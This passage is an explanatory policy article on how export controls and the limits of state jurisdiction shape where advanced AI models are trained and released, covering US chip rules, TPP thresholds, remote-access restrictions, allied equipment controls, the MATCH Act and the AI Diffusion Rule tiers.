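# Export controls and jurisdictional limits on where advanced AI models are developed and released

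## What a government can and cannot reach

An export control requires a government licence before a good, a piece of software or a technology may go to a given place, person or use. Since 2022 the United States has applied such controls to the advanced chips that companies use to train and run artificial intelligence (AI) models, mainly to keep those chips from China. Governments also try to influence foreign AI companies through import taxes, conditions on selling to the home market, and agreements with other governments. They use these indirect means because they cannot simply send inspectors into a laboratory in another country.

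How well these controls work depends partly on what a state can legally do beyond its borders and partly on where the people, machines and files behind a model are located.

### Writing a rule and enforcing it

International lawyers distinguish between a state's jurisdiction to prescribe, which is its legal authority to make a rule that covers someone, and its jurisdiction to enforce, which is its authority to make that person comply. A state often has jurisdiction to prescribe without jurisdiction to enforce.

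The leading case arose from a collision in August 1926, when the French mail steamer *Lotus* hit the Turkish collier *Boz-Kourt* on the high seas and eight Turkish nationals died. Turkish police arrested the French officer of the watch when the *Lotus* reached Constantinople, and a Turkish court sentenced him to eighty days in prison. France protested that Turkey had no authority over what a Frenchman did on a French ship, but the Permanent Court of International Justice (1927) sided with Turkey. It held that a state may not exercise its power in any form on another state's territory unless some rule permits it, but that within its own territory a state has "a wide measure of discretion" to apply its laws to events abroad. Turkey could try the officer because he had come ashore. If the *Lotus* had returned to France, Turkish law would still have applied to him, but Turkey could not have arrested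 him there.

In practice, states now justify rules that apply abroad by pointing to a recognised link. The American Society of International Law's *Jurisdictional, Preliminary, and Procedural Concerns* (2014), part of a handbook for judges, lists the usual links, including territory, which covers conduct inside the country, and nationality, which covers a country's own citizens and companies wherever they act. States may also punish a few foreign acts against their security, such as espionage and counterfeiting, and a few crimes that concern every state, such as piracy.

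A state may regulate conduct abroad that has a substantial effect at home. This link, known as effects, matters most for AI because a model that a company trains in one country can write code for customers or criminals in another. The handbook treats effects as a branch of territory, while the American Law Institute's more recent restatement, which H2O's *Territorial Principle* reprints, gives it its own section. The European Union can rely on such links too. Ryngaert (2015), in *The concept of jurisdiction in international law*, analyses jurisdiction as something that both states and regional organisations exercise.

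Governments enforce their laws mostly within their own territory. As the American Society of International Law explains, the United States may not seize property abroad to satisfy an American judgment, even when the American court had full authority over the case. Its officers may investigate or arrest people on foreign soil only if the host state consents. But the United States may seize assets within its own borders. A government that wants a foreign company to obey therefore looks for something within its reach that the company needs, such as a bank account, a subsidiary, a customer or a supplier.

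American courts also limit how far U.S. statutes reach abroad. The U.S. Supreme Court held in *Morrison v. National Australia Bank Ltd* (2010) that a statute applies only within the United States unless it clearly indicates otherwise. In *RJR Nabisco v. European Community* (2016), the Court turned this presumption into a two-step test. *Throwback Thursday* (2026), from Transnational Litigation Blog, traces the test's history. A judge first asks whether Congress clearly meant the statute to apply abroad. If not, the judge identifies the statute's "focus" and asks whether the conduct relevant to it took place in the United States. The Court read the second step strictly in *Abitron v. Hetronic*, a 2023 trademark case, requiring some of the infringing conduct to occur in the United States even if American consumers were confused.

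Whether a US AI law covers foreign companies depends a good deal on its wording. A safety statute that regulated the training of models and did not mention foreign laboratories would probably not apply to training abroad, even if a foreign model later caused harm in the United States. A statute that regulated offering models to American customers would be much more likely to cover foreign companies.

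### What goes into a model

A developer needs chips, a data centre to house and power them, skilled staff and a large body of data to build an advanced model. Training uses these to produce the model's weights, which are the numbers the model learns. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run the model.

A government can keep control of data centres much more easily than staff, data or model weights. A data centre is a building with a grid connection, and the state it stands in controls it. Staff can emigrate. Data and weights are files, and a model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte and fits on a pocket drive.

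Chips are portable too, but developers need them in enormous numbers. *Securing the AGI Laurel*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, estimates that OpenAI trained GPT-4 on about 25,000 graphics processing units (GPUs), the type of chip that does most AI work. It estimates that the largest American training cluster at the time, built by xAI in Memphis, had about 100,000. Very few companies can make the best chips, or the machines and parts needed to make them.

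| Step | Leading companies | Where |
|---|---|---|
| Designing AI chips | Nvidia, AMD | United States |
| Software for chip design | Synopsys, Cadence | United States |
| The most advanced lithography machines, which print circuits with extreme-ultraviolet light | ASML | Netherlands |
| Other chip-making equipment | Applied Materials, Lam Research, Tokyo Electron | United States, Japan |
| Fabricating the chips | TSMC | Taiwan |
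| High-bandwidth memory (HBM), the stacked memory that advanced AI chips need | SK Hynix, Samsung | South Korea |

No government controls the whole supply chain. The United States has the strongest position but depends on other countries. The Carnegie Endowment's *The Trump Administration May Be About to Repeal the AI Diffusion Rule* (2025) warned that Japan and the Netherlands have many ways to delay restrictions on chip-making equipment. Washington can fall back on the foreign direct product rule, which extends American controls to items that companies abroad make with certain US technology or equipment.

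China is building its own chip supply chain. Huawei designs the Ascend AI chips, and the Chinese manufacturer SMIC makes advanced chips on older lithography machines. According to CSIS, SMIC reached the 7-nanometre generation in 2022 by splitting each fine pattern into several coarser exposures.

### Three ways to release a model

With hosted access, customers use the model over a network while the weights stay on computers that the developer controls. The developer can watch for misuse, cut off a user, patch the model or withdraw it. Regulators can also make use of this control, because an order to the developer takes effect for every customer at once.

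A developer can instead license the weights to particular customers, such as a cloud company or a government that wants to run the model on its own machines. Those customers then hold copies, and control over the copies depends on the contract and on the customers' security.

An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone may download. Users can modify it, remove its safeguards and run it without telling anybody. The developer can take down the download page but cannot recall copies that people have already downloaded.

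Hosted access is one form of what export lawyers call remote access, which means using chips or a model over a network without taking possession of them. Renting chips in a distant data centre is another form, and it has caused regulators more trouble.

### How an export licence works

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, runs most American export controls under the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). BIS's *Part 734* (2026) defines the scope of the regulations, which cover everything inside the United States and every US-origin item wherever it is. They also cover foreign-made goods with enough controlled American content, which for most destinations means more than 25% by value. They exclude published software and information.

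An export is any shipment or transmission out of the United States. A reexport is a shipment from one foreign country to another, so a chip that goes from Nvidia to Singapore and on to Shanghai may need American permission twice. A change of user or use within one foreign country can also count as a controlled transfer. The origin of goods is not one of the standard grounds of jurisdiction. A foreign reseller that obeys an American reexport rule may do so less because it thinks the rule legally binds it than because it wants the next shipment.

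Most items under the regulations need no licence. When one is needed, the seller applies to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which considers the item, its intended use and the reliability of everyone involved. BIS's *Part 750* (2026) sets the timetable. Within nine days, BIS decides the application itself or refers it to other departments, chiefly Defense, State and Energy. They have thirty days to recommend approval or denial, and a department that doesn't reply counts as having no objection. Disputes go through a series of committees and can reach the President. The process should take at most ninety days, though time spent on such things as checks on the buyer doesn't count. A licence covers only the items, uses and parties in the application. It can carry conditions, and BIS can revoke it without notice.

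The effect of a licence requirement depends heavily on the policy officials apply when they review applications. In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved certain chips for China from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. Exporters still need a licence for these chips. The conditions in the Federal Register text include a cap on shipments to China and Macau at half the volume shipped to users in the United States, and checks by the buyer to keep unauthorised parties from using the chips remotely.

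The regulations use total processing performance (TPP) to determine which chips count as advanced. TPP is the number of operations a chip performs per second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of the operation. Multiplying by bit length corrects for chips performing more operations per second on shorter numbers. Nvidia's H100, a 2022 chip that has become the common yardstick, performs about 990 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 990 × 16, or 15,800.

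Analysts often convert a mixed stock of chips into H100-equivalents, the number of H100s that would supply the same computing power on paper. A US rule of January 2025 would have limited most countries to 50,000 H100-equivalents each through 2027, according to the Carnegie Endowment. The conversion is approximate because two chips with the same total processing performance (TPP) can perform very differently if one has slower memory, weaker links to its neighbours or worse software.

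A tariff is a tax that an importer pays to its own government on goods entering the country. It makes foreign goods more expensive but doesn't determine who may have them. An export licence is permission to send goods out of the country, and the government can refuse it regardless of price. A domestic safety rule, such as a duty to test a model before release or to report accidents, governs how a company builds or runs its product, whether or not anything crosses a border. It is the only one of the three that addresses how the model should behave.

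### One model, three developers

Suppose that three companies each build the same model, using 10,000 H100s or their equivalent.

The first is an American company that trains the model in Texas and offers it as a hosted service. The US government has jurisdiction over the whole operation. Congress can pass a safety law, and officials can then inspect the data centre, question staff and fine the company. Whether Congress passes such a law is a political question.

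Export law gives the government some further control. Sending the weights abroad is an export, and showing controlled technology to a foreign engineer in Texas counts as a "deemed export". But no general rule now requires a licence for weights. The Biden administration created such a requirement in January 2025 as part of its AI Diffusion Rule, the Trump administration declined to enforce it, and BIS formally removed it in November 2026. BIS can still impose a licence requirement on a single company by sending it an "is informed" letter.

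The EU cannot enforce its laws in Texas. But if a company there offers its model in Europe, the EU can set conditions, as it does through its AI Act, and can collect fines from the company's European offices and revenue.

The second company is Chinese and rents its chips in a Malaysian data centre that somebody else owns. Until recently, this arrangement fell into a gap in American export rules. The rules already required a licence to supply advanced chips to any company headquartered in China, wherever it operated, as Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026) sets out. But BIS had long advised that they did not cover selling computing capacity, because the provider ships nothing to the user. In May 2025, according to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* (2025), BIS warned that foreign companies training models for Chinese customers could be added to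 its Entity List, a register of parties that need a licence to receive American goods, if those models could support weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence.

BIS moved to close the gap in November 2026. Its new rule requires a licence for advanced chips when the parties know that a data centre, anywhere in the world, will give companies headquartered in China or certain other countries access to more than 12 million TPP in total, according to the National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). That is about 750 H100s, by a conversion reported in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). The Chinese company in this example rents about 158 million TPP, thirteen times the threshold. The rule also covers chips already in place, and gives operators serving such customers ninety days to get a licence. Most new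 shipments of advanced chips to Malaysia and four other countries now also need a licence whoever the customer is, with an exception for companies headquartered in the United States.

The legal basis for restricting remote access to advanced AI chips is not entirely secure. *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), an analysis by the law firm WilmerHale, points out that BIS appears to be claiming power over a service that non-Americans provide outside the United States. BIS had earlier backed a bill in Congress to grant such power, apparently because it thought it needed the legislation.

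In practice, enforcement depends on Malaysia's cooperation, because American officials cannot enter a data centre in Johor uninvited. They can threaten to cut off future chips, add companies to the Entity List or restrict imports from countries that tolerate evasion. So far the threats seem to have worked on the Malaysian government. CNA's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026) reports that the trade minister told operators to comply, and The Straits Times' *Malaysia talks with US on AI chip curbs, tightens controls* (2026) reports that a second minister said the same a week later.

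Knowing whom to act against is harder. The Straits Times' *Not all data centres need to declare GPUs under new US rule* (2026) reported that the trade ministry did not have details of the operators' Chinese customers. An analyst in the article noted that landlords who rent out only space and power may not know who ultimately uses the machines. Malaysia is planning a disclosure law. The EU has almost no power over this training run and can act only if the company offers the finished model in Europe.

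The third company is Chinese, trains on Huawei chips at home and publishes the weights. The United States claims some authority over this company too. BIS guidance of May 2025 warned that using Huawei's Ascend chips anywhere risks breaking American law. Mondaq's *Trump Administration Charts New Path On AI Export Controls* (2025) explains that the warning rests on General Prohibition 10, which forbids selling, storing or using an item under the regulations while knowing that someone broke export law to supply it. BIS suspects that Chinese companies broke export law to produce many of these chips. As in the *Lotus* case, the claim matters only as far as the state can enforce it. It might deter a company in Frankfurt or Kuala Lumpur that is thinking of buying Ascends, but will hardly affect a developer in Shenzhen with no American business.

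Governments can still act before training and after release. Before training, the United States, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea can restrict the machines and memory that Chinese chipmakers need, which affects how many chips the developer can get in later years but not the ones it already owns. After release, American and European regulators can set rules for domestic companies that host the model or build products on it. They can also issue orders to the developer, but they have little means of enforcing them if it has no office, assets or paying customers in their territory. Users who have already downloaded the weights can keep running them in private.

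### Four views on what to do

People who study this problem disagree about which levers are worth pulling.

- **Restrict chips.** Computing power is the one ingredient that the United States and its allies can still withhold, so they should keep advanced chips, and the machines that make them, out of China's reach.
- **Sell chips widely.** Restriction costs American companies their markets and gives China a reason to build its own industry, so the United States should export freely and keep the world dependent on its technology.
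- **Govern through market access.** A large market can set conditions for every company that wants its customers, wherever that company trains its models.
- **Seek agreement between governments.** Only China can enforce rules on developers inside China, so any limit that is meant to bind them needs Beijing's consent.

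## The case for restricting chips

Chips are the input a government has the best chance of withholding if it wants to slow a developer in another country without that country's consent. People who favour restricting chips point out that sellers can count them, few companies can make the best ones, and developers need them in enormous numbers.

Chris McGuire's *China's AI Chip Deficit*, written for the Council on Foreign Relations, gives perhaps the most forceful version of this argument. McGuire holds that the United States leads only in computing power, while China equals or surpasses it in data, research talent, algorithms, applications and electricity. On this view, selling China the best American chips would give away the only advantage the United States has.

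The case for restricting chips rests largely on the growth in computing power used to train leading models. McGuire estimates that the computing power behind the largest training runs has grown 4.2-fold a year since 2018. At that rate, a company with exactly enough chips for this year's largest run has about a quarter of what it needs next year and about an eighteenth the year after, so stockpiled and smuggled chips help only for a while. CSIS reaches a similar conclusion from a less optimistic starting point. It thinks China can probably already build clusters as large as the biggest American ones of early 2025, but expects a single leading model to need millions of chips by 2030. According to CSIS, the controls are meant to make entry difficult enough that improvised supplies no longer suffice, which doesn't require a perfect embargo.

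The case for restricting chips depends on AI developers needing more and more of them. If developers learn to get the same results from far fewer chips, the restrictions will be less effective, and CSIS expects Chinese researchers to work on this.

### What supporters want from the controls

The official aim of the chip restrictions is military. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) justified its rules by citing China's policy of using civilian technology for military purposes and its goal of having a world-class military by 2049. BIS's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) lists the uses that concern the agency, including weapons design, battlefield intelligence, cyberattacks and mass surveillance.

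Some supporters care more about safety, and worry that companies in a close race will skimp on testing. A developer can spend several months making a model safe and still be ahead if its lead is two years, but not if it is two months. BIS raises a related concern when it warns that large models could make it easier for non-experts to build biological or nuclear weapons, and could lead to increasingly autonomous tools. But it treats the danger as a reason to keep such models out of Chinese hands, not as a reason to buy time for safety work. The safety argument also depends on the leading companies using their lead to make models safer, which export controls on their rivals don't require them to do.

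Washington can also use chips as leverage. Chinese companies want them, and Washington can release them a little at a time in return for something else. McGuire thinks China has been bargaining too, and that its refusal to import Nvidia's H20, a weaker chip for the Chinese market, was almost certainly a ploy to get better chips approved.

These aims conflict more than their supporters sometimes suggest. Someone who wants to deny computing power to the Chinese military has no reason ever to lift the controls, but a negotiator can gain something from them only by credibly offering to lift them.

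### The rules of 2022 and 2023

BIS issued the first controls on 7 October 2022. The rule required a licence to send high-performance chips, or computers containing them, to China. According to McGuire, the threshold was about the level of Nvidia's A100, a chip from 2020. The rule also restricted the machines that make advanced chips. It used the nationality link in international law to restrict how Americans, wherever they worked, could help Chinese factories produce those chips.

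The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) imposed the controls without first publishing a draft for comment. Some commenters later asked for more time to prepare, and BIS (2023) replied that a six-month delay would have let Chinese buyers stock up on chip-making machines.

The 2022 export controls restricted chips based on both their processing power and the speed of the links between them. Nvidia slowed the links and sold the modified chips in China as the A800 and H800. CSIS counts about 790,000 of these chips that reached China before BIS closed this loophole in October 2023.

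The 2023 rule dropped link speed and relied on total processing performance (TPP) and performance density, which is TPP divided by the area of the chip's processing dies in square millimetres. Without the density measure, a designer could split one powerful chip into several small ones, each under the TPP limit, for the customer to wire together.

BIS used these measures to sort data-centre chips into two tiers. Sellers needed a licence to send an upper-tier chip to China, and officials would presume against granting it. They could ship a lower-tier chip if they notified BIS and it raised no objection within 25 days. BIS also extended the licence requirement to several dozen other countries, mainly because it feared that buyers there would pass chips on. Officials would presume in favour of approving sales to most of those countries, unless the buyer was headquartered in China or another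 country under an American arms embargo.

### Working out the numbers for the H100 and H20

Nvidia's H100 performs about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second. Its TPP is therefore 1,979 × 8, or about 15,800, which is 3.3 times the upper-tier limit of 4,800. Calculating TPP from the chip's 16-bit performance gives the same result. A chip would reach the limit at 600 trillion 8-bit operations per second or 300 trillion 16-bit operations per second.

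CSIS gives the H100's speed as 4 petaflops, or 4,000 trillion operations per second, about double the number above. That figure is for "sparse" calculations, in which the chip skips some of the zeros. The rule counts only the "dense" speed, with no skipping.

The H20 is a cut-down H100 that Nvidia designed after the 2023 rule. TweakTown's *NVIDIA's tweaked H20 AI GPU enters mass production in Q2 2024* (2024) lists it at 296 trillion operations per second, with a performance density of 2.9. At 8 bits, its total processing performance (TPP) is 296 × 8, or 2,368. Chiao's *GPU Performance (Data Sheets) Quick Reference (2023)* lists 148 trillion operations per second at 16 bits, which gives the same TPP. The H100 has a die of 814 square millimetres and a performance density of about 19.

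| Test in the October 2023 rule | Tier | H100 | H20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TPP of 4,800 or more | Upper | Caught | Not caught |
| TPP of 1,600 or more, and density of 5.92 or more | Upper | Caught | Not caught: density too low |
| TPP from 2,400 up to 4,800, and density from 1.6 up to 5.92 | Lower | Already in upper tier | Not caught: TPP is 32 short |
| TPP of 1,600 or more, and density from 3.2 up to 5.92 | Lower | Already in upper tier | Not caught: density too low |

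The H20 missed the third test by just over 1%. This was very likely deliberate, and the semiconductor research firm SemiAnalysis described Nvidia at the time as "perfectly straddling the line".

Nvidia gave up about 85% of the H100's processing power to bring the H20 under the export thresholds, but it kept the memory. The H20 has 96 gigabytes and can move 4 terabytes a second. A model that is answering users spends much of its time fetching weights from memory, and total processing performance (TPP), the measure used in the thresholds, doesn't include memory speed. SemiAnalysis calculated that one of Nvidia's new chips for China would run a trained language model over 20% faster than an H100. So a chip that was poor for training could be very good for running models, and BIS had written its thresholds with training in mind.

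The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, argued for restricting the H20. According to Fidelity's *Nvidia faces $5.5 billion charge as US restricts chip sales to China*, the institute wrote that Tencent was running H20s at a site where it had trained a large model, and that this probably broke a separate control on supercomputers. On 9 April 2025 the US government told Nvidia by letter that it needed a licence to sell the chip in China, but did not change the published thresholds. The requirement also covered AMD's MI308 and equivalent chips (Fortune, 2025). Nvidia took a charge of $4.5 billion for inventory and orders it could no longer use (Nvidia, 2025).

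As this episode shows, a company can design a chip to fall just below any numerical threshold. The government can close the gap within days by sending a letter, but it can drop a requirement just as quickly. The Trump administration reversed its position on the H20 that July, and in January 2026 it opened case-by-case review for the much stronger H200.

### Machines, memory and named companies

Withholding chips wouldn't achieve much for long if Chinese factories could make equally good ones. Washington had begun trying to limit China's chip-making ability before it restricted any AI chips. In 2018, the first Trump administration started pressing the Netherlands to stop ASML from selling extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines to China, as the Washington think tank CNAS (2026) recounts. BIS added its own controls on chip-making equipment in October 2022 and widened them in October 2023 and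 December 2024.

The December 2024 rule also covered high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which gives the United States a second way to limit Chinese production of AI chips. McGuire cites an estimate that a shortage of HBM limited Huawei's 2025 output more than a shortage of processors did. BIS also clarified that the digital keys that unlock or renew chip-design software need the same licence as the software itself. A Chinese designer that already has the software may therefore be unable to use it after its subscription expires.

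Besides controlling types of goods, BIS restricts particular buyers through the Entity List. In December 2024 it added Chinese chip factories and toolmakers, and marked some of them with a footnote that subjects them to tighter rules on foreign-made equipment. Suppliers can easily check whether a customer is on the list, but a listed company can set up a new company that isn't. In a statement that Senate Democrats published, Senator Pete Ricketts, a Republican, complained of a patchwork that Beijing gets around with front companies. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that wants tighter controls, would rather restrict the most important machines for all of China, regardless of which company orders them.

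### How American law reaches a factory in Taiwan

TSMC makes Nvidia's chips in Taiwan, and it would make China's best chips too if Chinese designers could order them there. The United States has no authority over Taiwanese territory, so it relies on the foreign direct product rule.

Suppose a company in Shenzhen designs an AI chip with a TPP of 6,000 and asks TSMC to manufacture it. The chip may contain no American parts, so the ordinary test of American content doesn't cover it. But it can still count as a "direct product" of American technology if an important piece of the factory's equipment is American, or is itself the product of certain American technology or software. Because the chip is also over the performance limit and going to China, TSMC needs an American licence to deliver it, and BIS would be expected to refuse.

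TSMC complies with US export controls because it can't run its factories without American machines, parts and software. The US claim of jurisdiction would have little effect if the company could buy everything it needs elsewhere.

The rule also depends on what the manufacturer knows about its customers. McGuire notes that TSMC illicitly made nearly three million processor dies for Huawei in 2023 and 2024, even though Huawei was one of the best-known companies on the Entity List.

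In December 2024 BIS applied the same reasoning to chip-making machines. Chinese companies had kept buying them from suppliers outside the United States, and BIS noted that many of those machines still depended on American technology. One new rule covers certain advanced machines bound for China or other countries under an American arms embargo. Another covers a wider range of equipment when the buyer is a specially marked company on the Entity List. Under both rules, a single chip from a factory that uses American tools can bring a foreign machine under American law. BIS found such tools so common in chip factories that it told exporters to presume that any machine containing a chip meets this part of the test.

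Read literally, that covers nearly every modern machine in the industry. BIS then gave up much of this power by exempting most shipments from certain allied countries, including the Netherlands and Japan, reasoning that their governments can control the equipment themselves. The exemption doesn't cover South Korea or Taiwan.

### Where the allies differ

Because of the exemption, American policy on the most important machines depends largely on the Dutch and Japanese governments. Both reached an agreement with the United States in 2023 and tightened their own rules that year and the next. Zhang (2026) reports in *Netherlands Seeks To Block US Bill Restricting China’s Access To Chipmaking Tools* that the Netherlands now requires licences for some of ASML's deep-ultraviolet machines, an older type than the extreme-ultraviolet ones.

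Dutch and Japanese rules are looser than the American ones. FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group that supports tighter controls, says that Chinese chipmakers have imported hundreds of older deep-ultraviolet machines and used them to make advanced chips by exposing each pattern several times. American toolmakers also may not service equipment in Chinese factories that make advanced chips, but, according to ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?*, the Dutch company ASML and Japan's Tokyo Electron still may, even if they can no longer sell those machines there.

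A lithography machine needs spare parts, software updates and visits from engineers, while a chip mostly runs until it fails or its owner replaces it. A ban on servicing would therefore reduce the value of machines that China bought years ago, which a ban on sales can't do.

South Korea and Taiwan have less freedom to set their own export policies, because the American rules apply directly to their companies. SK Hynix and Samsung make nearly all their advanced memory in South Korea, but they use American equipment, as TSMC does. The United States needs these governments to tolerate its rules, and preferably to help enforce them, more than it needs them to pass matching rules.

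### The bills before Congress

Members of both parties want to end the allied exception. The Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act, or MATCH Act, came before both chambers in April 2026. Ricketts introduced the Senate version with the Democrats Andy Kim and Chuck Schumer and the Republican Jim Risch, and Michael Baumgartner, a Republican, led a bipartisan group in the House. Their reasons are commercial as well as security-related. American toolmakers have lost Chinese sales that Dutch and Japanese rivals could still make, and the sponsors want the same restrictions to apply to everybody.

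Under the Senate version, as Zhang describes it, the government would have 150 days, extendable by up to 90, to persuade allies to match American controls. If that failed and further delay would seriously harm American security, the Commerce Department itself would have to restrict the foreign equipment. Tom's Hardware expects it to use the foreign direct product rule, since virtually every advanced chip-making tool uses some American technology. BIS already claimed most of that jurisdiction in 2024, but under the bill officials could no longer leave it unused indefinitely.

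Supporters of the MATCH Act see the deadline as the point of the bill, because allies have less reason to act while the threat is only a possibility. But the deadline could also give Chinese buyers eight months to stockpile. BIS refused to give six months' notice in 2022 for that reason.

The bill is close to becoming law. Maggie Eastland reported for Bloomberg in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that on 3 December 2026 the last of the lawmakers whose approval it needed agreed to put it in the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for half a century. An earlier draft would have banned companies such as ASML from servicing restricted machines in China, but negotiators softened this to require American permission.

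The same package includes two other measures. The AI Overwatch Act would block sales to China for at least 18 months of chips in the class of Nvidia's Blackwell, which is one generation beyond the H200. It would also restrict Chinese companies' remote use of advanced chips in foreign data centres. The Chip Security Act would require a way to track the location or inventory of advanced chips sent abroad.

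European governments are trying to stop the MATCH Act. The Dutch foreign minister told reporters in Beijing on 25 November that the aim was to keep it from passing. Five days later, Germany, France, Belgium, Portugal and Sweden backed the Dutch position at a meeting of EU trade ministers, according to *European allies oppose U.S. chip export control bill* (2026), a report by China's state news agency Xinhua that draws on Politico. The EU's trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, said that controls between allies "must be agreed, not imposed". ASML has a lot to lose, since it expects about 20% of its sales this year to come from China. German companies supply it with key parts.

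Šefčovič also said that European controls work and that nothing leaks through them. This doesn't really answer the American complaint, because the bill's supporters object mainly to sales and repairs that European law allows.

Washington can probably make ASML comply for the same reason it can make TSMC comply, but it is less clear whether Washington gains by doing so. A company that loses Chinese sales because of an American component has a reason to replace it, and firms warned BIS about this as early as the 2022 rule. The allies also do things that American officials can't, such as inspecting exporters on their own soil and investigating shipments, and they may do so less willingly for a policy they opposed. CSIS's *New Momentum, Old Problems* calls the bill's premise "politically ambitious and operationally ambiguous".

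The MATCH Act would also write existing equipment controls into statute, so that no president could lift them alone. That is a large part of its appeal to supporters who want to keep advanced chip-making out of China permanently. But it would make the controls less useful in negotiations, because the president could no longer promise to relax them without Congress's approval.

### What restriction leaves untouched

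Export controls affect only future shipments. CSIS estimated that by the end of 2025 China would have about 2.7 million chips that American companies had modified for the Chinese market. The controls didn't cover any of these chips when Nvidia designed them, and a later rule can't bring them back. The Chip Security Act's tracking requirement wouldn't help either, since it applies to chips that haven't yet been exported.

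The controls also cannot remove what Chinese engineers already know. McGuire's case for them depends on the claim that China at least matches the United States in research talent and algorithms. BIS acknowledged in 2024 that China had responded to the equipment controls by funding research, building more factories and supporting its own toolmakers. Supporters generally reply that this effort is real but slow, and that delaying China by several years is worthwhile. McGuire expected the best American chips to go from five times as powerful as Huawei's in late 2025 to seventeen times by late 2027.

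Chip controls also create no duty for foreign laboratories to test their models, report accidents or protect their weights from theft. A Chinese developer that can't buy an H100 may even feel more pressure to skip these precautions if it is trying to catch up with less computing power. Washington could try to attach safety conditions to chip licences, but it would have to be willing to allow the sales and able to check what the laboratory did afterwards.

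## The case for selling chips widely

People who favour wide sales want as many developers as possible to build their models on American chips, and so to depend on American suppliers. The best-known advocates of this view have been David Sacks, an investor who advised President Trump on AI, and Jensen Huang, who co-founded Nvidia and, according to ITPro's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang resigns*, ran it until November 2026. Jeffrey Kessler, the Under Secretary of Commerce in charge of BIS, has defended a narrower version.

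Much of the argument is about software. Programmers write code for Nvidia's chips with CUDA, Nvidia's programming tools, and that code has to be reworked to run on Huawei's chips. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework*, from early 2025, describes what a customer would have to do to leave American suppliers, including moving its data, rebuilding its applications and retraining its staff. Switching gets harder the longer the customer stays, so a sale today makes later sales more likely. By the same reasoning, refusing to sell helps Huawei, because Chinese engineers who can't get Nvidia chips have to make Huawei's software work, and each fault they fix makes Huawei's chips easier to sell to other customers.

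Sales also pay for research. Designing a new chip costs about the same whether Nvidia sells one million or five million, so every foreign customer helps fund the next design. On this view, barring Nvidia from China gives Huawei a protected market, where customers who would otherwise have bought Nvidia's better chips fund Huawei's research instead.

Supporters of wide sales also think that selling chips preserves American leverage. Buyers who expect more shipments have a reason not to displease Washington, and they lose that reason once they are cut off. The Carnegie Endowment worries that if the United States dropped its restrictions everywhere outside the embargoed countries, it would lose leverage over undecided governments, which wouldn't need to offer anything beyond the purchase price to get chips. Both points seem right to some extent. Dependence gives Washington leverage only if officials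 can stop deliveries and buyers believe that they might, which requires some kind of licence.

### China and everywhere else

The case for selling to China is much harder to make than the case for selling to Germany or Malaysia. Kessler said in May 2025 that the administration would share American AI with trusted countries while keeping it from adversaries, according to ABC News' *Trump administration rescinds curbs on AI chip exports to foreign markets*. His argument supports wide sales but excludes China, while Huang and Sacks also supported selling some advanced chips to China.

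Every chip sold to China adds to the computing power that Washington has been trying to limit, so a sale makes strategic sense only if it holds back Chinese chipmakers more than it helps Chinese AI developers.

Elsewhere, the main danger is that the chips, or access to them, will pass to Chinese companies. This danger is probably slight in Europe, and a European Commission spokesman told ABC News that the EU was an economic opportunity for the United States, not a security risk. The danger is greater in Southeast Asia, where Chinese companies rent a lot of computing capacity. Carnegie also worries that generous subsidies and flexible regulation in the Gulf will draw a strategic industry to countries that don't share American interests.

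### The three tiers of the AI Diffusion Rule

The Biden administration tried to draw such distinctions in its last days. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, sorted countries into three tiers.

| Tier | Members | Access to advanced chips |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18 close allies, including Britain, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan | No limit |
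| 2 | Most other countries, including India, Israel, Poland, Malaysia, Brazil and the United Arab Emirates (UAE) | About 50,000 H100-equivalents per country through 2027, with ways to get more |
| 3 | Countries under an American arms embargo, including China and Russia | Officials presume against every licence |

Buyers in the middle tier had several ways to exceed the cap. A company could buy up to about 1,700 H100-equivalents a year without a licence, and these didn't count towards its country's total. A government could double the cap by signing an agreement with Washington. A local company that met strict security standards and cut its supply ties with China could build up to about 320,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2027. American cloud companies with trusted status could build in the middle tier if they kept at least half of their AI computing power in the United States and put no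 more than 7% in any one middle-tier country.

CSIS expected these provisions to push business towards the American cloud companies. A Malaysian landlord with an empty building and a loan to repay would probably lease to a company that already had approval rather than wait for its own. The rule therefore had one aim in common with supporters of wide sales, to keep the world on American technology, but it favoured having American companies hold the chips.

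### Objections to the tiers

The cap allowed fewer new chips than its headline number suggested, because it measured total computing power and each newer chip used up more of it. Nvidia's B200, from the Blackwell generation, performs about 2,250 trillion 16-bit operations per second, which gives it a TPP of 2,250 × 16, or 36,000. The H100's TPP is 15,800, so a cap of 50,000 H100-equivalents allowed only about 22,000 B200s.

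CSIS thought the rule would hurt Malaysia most. Malaysia's data centres were on course to grow from 100 megawatts in 2023 to about 3,500 in 2027. An H100 draws roughly 1.4 kilowatts, counting its server and cooling, so the national cap of 50,000 H100s would use only about 70 megawatts. But Malaysia was also a good argument for the rule, because CSIS expected ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, to lease 628 megawatts there by 2027, about nine times as much power as the capped chips would need.

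The tiers also offended friendly governments. Poland and the Baltic states, which had strongly supported American security policy after Russia's invasion of Ukraine, were in the same tier as Yemen. Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, told the Senate that the rule signalled to 120 nations that they couldn't necessarily count on the United States for AI. Carnegie suggested keeping a tiered system but moving the whole EU, Israel and Switzerland into the top group.

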